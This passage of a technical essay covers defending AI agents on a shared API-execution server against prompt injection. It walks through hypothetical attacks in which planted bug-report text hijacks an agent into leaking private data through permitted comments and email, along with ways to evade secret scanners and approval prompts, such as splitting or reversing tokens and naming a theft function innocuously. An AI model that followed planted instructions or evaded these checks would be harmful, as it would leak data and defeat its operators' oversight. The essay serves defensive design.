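    POST  /repos/example-company/app/issues/*/labels
    POST  /repos/example-company/app/issues/*/comments

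api.notion.com     key: the "Known bugs" page only
    POST  /v1/search
    GET   /v1/blocks/*/children

slack.com          key: a bot that belongs to one channel
    POST  /api/chat.postMessage    (JSON only, link previews off)

api.sendgrid.com   key: may send mail and do nothing else
    POST  /v3/mail/send            (only to people who reported a bug)

on every request:
    drop all headers except Accept, Content-Type, Notion-Version
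    attach the key listed for the host
    return redirects to the code instead of following them
    log the run, method, path, status and text sent
```

The conditions in brackets depend on the request body, so OpenShell's path rules couldn't express them, but a gateway written in ordinary code can. The path rules matter even though the GitHub key is narrow, because GitHub's permission to write to issues covers adding labels, commenting, editing the issue's text and closing it, and the policy doesn't allow the last two. Cloudflare says a main reason to write a custom gateway is that some services don't offer permissions fine enough for an agent.

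In the first attempt, the planted issue contains instructions to fetch the contract page and send it to `crash-diagnostics.example`. The agent's code searches Notion, which returns only the known-bugs page. If an employee had shared the contract page with the agent by mistake, the code would get the text, but the gateway would refuse to send it because no line in the policy matches the attacker's domain.

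The second attempt asks the agent to post the contract terms in a comment. It fails only because the narrow Notion key again keeps the contract page out of the search results. If the agent could read that page, the rest of the policy wouldn't stop the attack. The comment would use a permitted host, method and path, the gateway would attach the company's key, and the terms would appear in public as before.

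The attacker also can't upload data to their own Notion account, because the gateway replaces the attacker's key and the policy has no rule that allows creating pages. Posting a link in Slack no longer makes Slack fetch the attacker's address, because the gateway turns off link previews in every message.

### The third attempt

The attacker can still steal what the agent legitimately reads. Suppose the known-bugs page describes an unpatched security hole in the login system. The attacker opens an issue that reports trouble logging in and asks the sorting agent to list all the known login problems in a comment "to help identify duplicates". The policy allows this, so the agent reads the page and publishes the vulnerability under the company's own name. The attacker could also ask for the list by email, because anyone who has reported a bug is a permitted recipient.

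The remedy is to replace free-text comments with a function such as `markDuplicate(issue, original)`. The code chooses only the two issue numbers, and the server writes "Duplicate of #412". If the repository has a thousand issues, the choice of the second number carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), roughly one character of ordinary text. A similar function could email reporters a fixed acknowledgment, and an employee would write anything longer.

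With this restriction, the agent can't explain why two reports are duplicates or ask for a missing version number, which are among the more useful things it could do with a bug report. To allow these, the company has to let the agent post free text in public, and then it can only limit how much data gets out and try to recognise it.

### Limits on volume

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, gives each agent a small proxy that holds the keys and limits the rate and size of the agent's requests. BackendBytes suggests a cap of 60 `execute` calls a minute per session. That will stop a confused agent that repeats the same call all night, but it hardly slows someone stealing data, because a single GitHub comment can hold up to 65,536 characters, enough for seven copies of the 9,000-character contract page.

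The most an agent can leak through comments in one run is the size limit per comment times the number of comments allowed. If the gateway accepts ten comments per run and 100 characters in each, that is 1,000 characters, and leaking the contract page would take nine runs. A password would still fit in a single comment. Tight limits suit an agent whose messages are short but would not work for one that writes reports.

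The server also has to count API requests, not `execute` calls, because a single `execute` call can contain a hundred requests. The counter therefore belongs in the request function, and it should be tied to something the agent's software can't change. BackendBytes' sample code takes the session's name from a header that the caller sends, so a caller can get a fresh allowance by sending a new name.

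### Scanning outgoing text

One of the two main ways scanners look for secrets is by matching a known format, such as the `ghp_` at the start of some GitHub tokens. Reversing the token or putting a space after each character defeats this, and the model's code can do either in one line.

The other is to measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up by character *i*. English prose scores a little over 4 bits per character. A long random string in base64, a common encoding that uses 64 characters, scores close to 6, so a threshold of about 5 separates them. But the same secret written in hexadecimal uses only sixteen different characters and can't score above log₂ 16, which is 4. It looks less random than English.

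Splitting a key works for a similar reason. A string of *n* characters contains at most *n* different ones, so its score can't exceed log₂ *n*. If a key is cut into sixteen-character pieces, no piece can score above 4 either. The small model in the eBay test may have struggled to split a key by itself, but on a search-and-execute server a program does the splitting reliably.

Contract terms and bug notes have no set format and look like any other prose. A scanner could compare outgoing text with the company's private documents, which would catch a copied paragraph but miss a summary, a translation, or the sentence "they pay 1.2 million a year". Scanning is still worth having because it takes little compute and catches accidents and lazy attackers. It also works better on incoming replies. If the server strips tokens from replies before the model's code receives them, it doesn't have to recognise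 disguised tokens in outgoing text later.

### Logs

OpenShell's log of blocked connections can't be the complete record of exfiltration attempts that NVIDIA claims on its promotional page, because the second and third attempts used only permitted connections. The log entries that matter most here are those for successful writes.

BackendBytes logs the session, method, path and status of each call, along with a hash of the body, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. A hash can confirm a suspected leak only if somebody can reproduce the body exactly. If the comment held a summary, or the contract page plus one extra word, the hash wouldn't match and the log wouldn't show what had leaked. The company may as well keep the full text of anything the agent publishes, since the public already has it. Private messages need more care. aiAuthZ encrypts the sensitive columns of its database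 and chains its log entries together so that an investigator can detect edits and deletions.

Alerts work for attacks that look unusual. BackendBytes reports that planted text in a supplier's catalogue once made an agent start preparing DELETE requests, and that an alarm went off when those requests passed twice their normal weekly level. The post gives no evidence for the story, though the method is sound. This kind of alert would miss one extra comment from an agent that comments every day.

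### What the rules cost

Method and path rules depend on decryption, which someone has to set up for a container. Cloudflare's containers don't decrypt `https` traffic for the gateway unless the developer turns that on. Without it, a rule that permits only GET requests would cover almost none of a modern program's traffic. The container must also trust a certificate that exists only while it runs, so the certificate has to be installed at every start. Some programs ignore the system's list of trusted certificates and need a separate setting. Decryption doesn't work with services that require a certificate from the client. NVIDIA's solution is to turn off decryption for those destinations, which also turns off key injection and every rule more specific than the domain.

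Deciding on the rules takes more work. The catalogue in deeflect's README contains 569 operations. At two minutes each, an administrator would need about 19 hours to go through them for one agent, and Cloudflare's API has more than four times as many. Services also add operations and change paths, so the rules need continual updates. The search-and-execute pattern became attractive because nobody had to list operations by hand, and detailed rules bring some of that work back.

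Strict rules also break legitimate requests in ways that are hard to predict. OpenShell rejects paths that contain an encoded slash, because the proxy and the service might split such a path differently. This is a good precaution, but many npm package names use encoded slashes, so NVIDIA had to provide a setting to permit them. NVIDIA advises running new rules in `audit` mode first and lists skipping this step as a common mistake. If the server already reads issues from strangers, attacks can still get through during this trial, so it is better to run it on old issues that the company has checked.

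### Where NVIDIA and Cloudflare disagree

| | NVIDIA | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Main control | A proxy that refuses all traffic not in the policy, with rules for each program, method and path | No network access, and a few functions that do specific things |
| Filtering web requests | The standard method | A fallback for code that needs existing libraries |
| Hiding keys from the agent | Recommended by its red team, but not mandatory | Central to the design |
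| Changing the rules | Log first, then enforce | Open access for setup, then close it |

Varda and colleagues prefer functions because a proxy has to understand the full meaning of every API call to decide whether to permit it, and web requests have many headers and parameters that could change that meaning. They find it easier to write a wrapper that contains only the permitted actions. The examples above support this, since `markDuplicate` can control the words in a comment, which a rule about paths can't do. However, a developer has to write and maintain a function for each action, and 56 services would need hundreds. Cloudflare's own search-and-execute server instead uses the general request function and limits the agent through the permissions that users grant.

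NVIDIA and Cloudflare both want the rules enforced outside the agent's process, which NVIDIA calls the core architectural decision behind OpenShell. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) calls application-level controls insufficient and recommends that the operating system enforce the limits. The guidance is about coding agents, which can start a second program, and the software that checked the first has no control over what the second one does. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Cloudflare's small JavaScript sandboxes, because code in them can't start other programs.

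They also sell different products, and each recommends the method its own product is good at. Varda and colleagues at Cloudflare admit that security bugs are more common in the JavaScript engine that isolates their sandboxes than in typical virtual machine software, so they add further layers of protection around it. NVIDIA's red team recommends a virtual machine. The example company could reasonably use both methods, with narrow functions on the shared server for anything outsiders can read and an operating-system sandbox around the agent.

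NVIDIA's red team recommends sending DNS lookups only to trusted resolvers. Cloudflare takes the same approach, and its containers can still look up names through its own DNS servers when internet access is switched off. Cloudflare correctly says this prevents theft through arbitrary DNS servers, but with either company's approach, data can still leak through lookups unless the resolver also refuses unlisted names.

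## Can the agent be built so that a hijacked model has nothing to send?

The attacker's request for a list of login problems got past the whole policy because one agent could read a stranger's issue, read the private known-bugs page and post in public. Those are Willison's three conditions, and a filter doesn't remove them. A developer can instead build the agent so that no session meets all three, or so that a stranger's text can't determine what the agent does next.

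### Two out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes the three conditions into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

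A new session starts with an empty context window. If a job needs all three properties in the same session, Meta says a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Property C is broader than Willison's condition because it includes changing things, so the rule also covers an injected instruction to delete data, even if no data is stolen.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trustworthy senders, deny it access to private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each of these stops the theft but makes the assistant less useful.

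A session connected to 56 services nearly always has all three properties. Meta suggests that tools could declare which properties a call has, so that software can permit the call, refuse it or ask a person for approval. A shared execution server is a good place for this check because it handles every API call. After a session reads a public issue, the server could refuse to fetch private pages for it. But the server would have no record of web pages that the agent read with its own browser.

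Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through, for example by browsing the internet first and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. By then the planted text may already be in the context window, so this is safe only if no way to send data out remains. The server can block its own outgoing requests, but it can't stop the chat window from sending data out by loading an image.

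### Three sessions for one queue of issues

The example company could divide the sorting job like this:

| Session | Text from strangers | Private data | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | The new issues | None | One of three labels on each issue |
| Matcher | The new issues | The known-bugs page | Nothing; it returns pairs of issue numbers |
| Reporter | None; it gets counts and issue numbers | The known-bugs page | The team's Slack channel |

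Ordinary code takes the matcher's pairs and writes "Duplicate of #412". The sorter can still follow a planted instruction, but it has nothing private to publish. The matcher can read the login problems but can't post them, and can leak only a few bits of information through its choice of issue number.

All three sessions can use the same shared server if each has its own connection and keys. The separation fails if the sessions pass free text to one another. An employee might want issue titles in the daily summary, but strangers write those titles, and a malicious one would reach a session that can read private notes and post to Slack. A memory file that the agent keeps between sessions would create the same problem. The company could have ordinary code paste the issue titles into the finished message, so that no model in that session reads them.

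### Writing the plan before reading the issues

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM (large language model) pattern, which is based on pasting in text that the model deciding what to do never sees. That privileged model sees the user's request. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns an answer.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this in 2025 with CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which software called an interpreter then runs. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that checks the call, its inputs and their tags and returns allow or deny.

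Suppose the employee asks the agent to sort the week's issues and explain each duplicate in a comment. A simplified plan could look like this, where `reader` is the quarantined model:

```
issues = github.list_issues("example-company/app", days=7)
notes  = notion.read_page("Known bugs")

for issue in issues:
    kind = reader("Bug, feature request or duplicate?", issue, notes)
    github.add_label(issue.number, kind)
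    if kind == "duplicate":
        text = reader("Which known bug is this, and why?", issue, notes)
        github.add_comment(issue.number, text)
```

1. The privileged model writes the plan from the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen any of the issues.
2. The interpreter fetches the issues and tags them as coming from strangers and readable by anyone.
3. It fetches the known-bugs page and tags it as readable only by the team.
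4. The quarantined model reads the planted issue. If the issue asks for the contract page, nothing happens, because this model can't call Notion and no line of the plan reads that page. Both earlier attempts to steal the contract terms fail here, however persuasive the wording.
5. If the issue asks for a list of login problems, the attack gets further. The quarantined model has the notes in front of it. It can answer "duplicate" and then return the list as `text`.
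6. The next line would post `text` in public. The interpreter knows that `text` came from both the issue and the notes, so only people who may read both may read it. That means the team. The policy refuses the comment.

The fixed plan stops the attack in step 4, and the tags stop the one in step 6. A system with the plan but no policy would have published the login problems.

The same policy would refuse a legitimate comment, because its text also comes from the notes. It would even refuse the labels, since `kind` depends on the notes and anyone can see a label. To allow any sorting, the company has to write an exception for answers from a short fixed list, which leak very little. Comments would need fixed wording or a person's approval.

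### Attack rates and task success

The best recent figures for CaMeL come from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026). In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they adapted AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with planted instructions, by giving each task to a team of agents in which one hands out work to the others. They ran 949 attacked tasks per model. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

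The average covers models with very different results. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and the work on adaptive attackers supports that caution. They also ran CaMeL with no security policies, so their figures measure the effect of the fixed plan and don't show how well the tags would stop a theft like the one in step 5.

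On 112 tasks from a separate benchmark for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's reply before seeing it. The agents did reasonably well only after the researchers added a description of each tool's output.

Task success falls more when the policies are switched on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that they halve CaMeL's task success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The drop may be smaller for other work, because most banking tasks end in a payment or some other action that a policy has to control.

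### Where the tracking broke

All the attacks that still succeeded in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the handover between agents. In their demonstration, every agent follows CaMeL's rules. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the database, which contains a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never shows this text to its own planner, but it pastes the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treats that request as its user's instructions and emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

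The repair splits each request into an instruction, which can't contain anything from a tool, and a set of values, which the receiving planner can't read. After this change, no attack succeeded, and task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A company that splits its work into sessions, as in the table above, needs the same separation whenever one session passes something to another.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL tags a value when the program changes it, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. Software outside the tracked part also reruns the plan after a policy refusal, which can depend on a secret. Each rerun may leak one bit, and nothing limits the number of reruns.

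They wrote a small programming language for agents and used a proof checker to verify that its tracking has no such holes, apart from what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, an agent written in this language did about as well as CaMeL did without its policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. These tasks are one part of one benchmark, so it isn't clear that the language would work with an API as large as GitHub's.

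CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the plan before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planner, which can write a better plan. In the example, the company would learn that the comments break its policy before the agent started, instead of after it had labelled half the issues. Because the number of times a loop will run isn't known in advance, the check includes cases that can't occur and may reject some safe plans.

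### Steps that only the stranger knows

A plan written in advance can't include steps that the agent learns about later. If the employee says "follow the steps in each bug report and see whether the app crashes", the agent learns the steps only by reading the strangers' reports.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to extend the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where almost every step depends on what appears. The planner writes a branch for everything it can foresee, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

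Attackers couldn't add steps to those plans, but they could influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement looked like a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it because its plan said to dismiss cookie banners. In the issue queue, an attacker could similarly get a feature request treated as a duplicate, which is only a nuisance unless the branch for duplicates does something useful to the attacker.

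### Code shows where the data goes

With ordinary tool calls, the private notes enter the context window and the model then writes a comment. Tracking software can't tell from the comment whether it came from the notes, so it has to treat everything the model writes after reading them as private. When a program instead puts `notes` into `text` and passes `text` to `add_comment`, the software can trace each variable. The `execute` tool of a shared server already receives programs of this kind.

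Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built an MCP server called TACIT on this principle. The agent writes its code in Scala, a language whose compiler can check what each piece of code has access to. Private data arrives in a sealed container. Code may transform the data, but only with functions that the compiler has confirmed can't write a file, use the network or have any other outside effect. If the code tries to send the data anywhere else, the compiler rejects it before it runs. If the code prints the container, the agent sees asterisks and the user sees the real text.

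TACIT was tested on a software project with a folder of secrets, using both planted instructions and users who asked for the secrets outright. With the containers, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. Without them, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in eleven. Agents using TACIT did their work about as well as with ordinary tools, slightly better on customer-service tasks and slightly worse on programming. On AgentDojo's standard tasks, TACIT blocked all but one attack.

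These results are encouraging for shared servers because any MCP agent can connect to TACIT without changes. They also partly address the substantial slowdowns that a survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), found in existing tracking systems. TACIT's compiler checks a typical program in under a second, much less time than the model takes to write it. TACIT isn't designed to stop leaks through timing, and its guarantee weakens when a program launches external software.

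Tracking data gets harder when a single program can reach every service. The tracker needs information about who can read the data each operation returns and who will see the data it writes. deeflect's catalogue has hundreds of operations, and who can see the data can change with an operation's inputs. For example, whether a GitHub comment is public depends on the repository. TACIT's containers protect only the data that somebody has marked as private.

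A bigger obstacle is that the agent works in rounds. On a search-and-execute server, the model writes a program, reads the result and writes another. By the second program it may have read the planted issue, so strangers' text could influence its plan. Felendler and colleagues showed that error messages carry the same risk.

Tags can also disappear between rounds. If the model reads the contract terms in one result and types them into its next program, they look like text the model made up. CaMeLoT treats text written directly into the program as trusted, which is reasonable for a planner that has never seen private or untrusted data but wrong for an ordinary agent. Odersky and colleagues point out this gap in CaMeL-style tracking, and TACIT closes it by keeping the data sealed from one call to the next. A company that adds a tracker to an existing server therefore also has to keep private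 results out of the model's view.

### What can a person approve?

Meta's rule falls back on human approval, which most agent software already uses, when an agent needs all three properties. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts during a task in 15 of the 21 systems it examined, and concluded that these prompts burden users more than any other kind of control.

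The server could show the employee the sorting program and ask for approval. A programmer could see that it reads one Notion page and comments on GitHub, but not what `text` will contain. The program is the same whether or not one of the thirty-one issues contains planted instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point about approvals that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. If the model has already been hijacked, it also chooses the names in the code, and can name a function that steals a page `formatDiagnostics`.

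The server should therefore ask the employee for approval just before it posts the comment, when it can show the finished text, who will be able to read it, and which private page it came from. An employee who saw a list of unpatched security holes labeled "anyone on the internet" would probably refuse.

How well an approval prompt works depends on the employee reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers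 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic used the study to promote a product that replaces these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so people protecting their own files may do better. But the decline over a session fits what one would expect from repetition, and 13.6% leaves a lot of room for improvement. Even after Anthropic strengthened the automatic check, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote to defeat it.

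Fewer approval prompts should help. The server doesn't need to request approval before it reads a public issue, adds one of three labels or posts in the team's own channel. It should request approval before it sends free text based on private data to someone who couldn't already read that data, before it does something nobody can undo, and before anyone adds a new destination. Five duplicate issues in a week would mean five prompts.

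Data tracking can pick out these calls automatically. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals that different agents needed on AgentDojo. The results for OpenAI's o3-mini were:

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking; asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
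| Tracks data; asks only when a policy fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the planner about the policies | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Kolluri and colleagues count this as a reduction in the user's work, which is true for an email from a colleague. Vouching for a stranger's bug report would be reckless, because one careless click turns the planted paragraph into a trusted instruction, and the agent won't ask again. Kolluri and colleagues' attack results assume that the user always spots a bad request, which the Anthropic study gives good reason to doubt.

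### The price in generality

One objection to these designs is that they remove the main benefit of a shared execution server, which is that an agent can use any of 56 services for a job nobody described beforehand. The Rule of Two forbids most combinations of those services in one session, writing the plan first rules out jobs that depend on what the agent finds, and tracking requires somebody to mark the data. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this type reduce completed tasks on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

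They reply that this comparison is unfair because the undefended agent gets credit for every task it finishes, while in practice somebody has to approve its risky steps. When nobody is available to approve anything, the agent with tracking finishes more than twice as many tasks as the one without. This argument is convincing for a company that checks its agents' actions, but less so for people who have given up checking, because the protected agent will seem worse to them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

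Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, argues that developers should give up on general browsing agents and build specialised ones whose limits are written in code. He founded a company that makes a browser agent and ran it for a year. He considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent logged in to a user's bank, email and work accounts. That holds for an agent with all of a user's logins, but a shared server doesn't have to give an agent that much access.

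The company can keep one server with a general catalogue and still limit what each session can reach. The agent that reads strangers' issues, for example, can have a connection that reaches only GitHub. An employee who needs an unusual combination can open a session with private data and several services, as long as that session reads nothing from outsiders. The only jobs this doesn't cover are those that need strangers' text, private data and a way to write to outsiders all at once. For those, the company has to choose between fixed wording and having a person read each message.

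I expect most small companies to start with separate sessions, because they need only a second key and a second connection. CaMeL-style tracking requires a new interpreter and a full set of labels, and it still substantially reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. It makes more sense for the operator of a large shared server, who can label GitHub's operations once for all customers.
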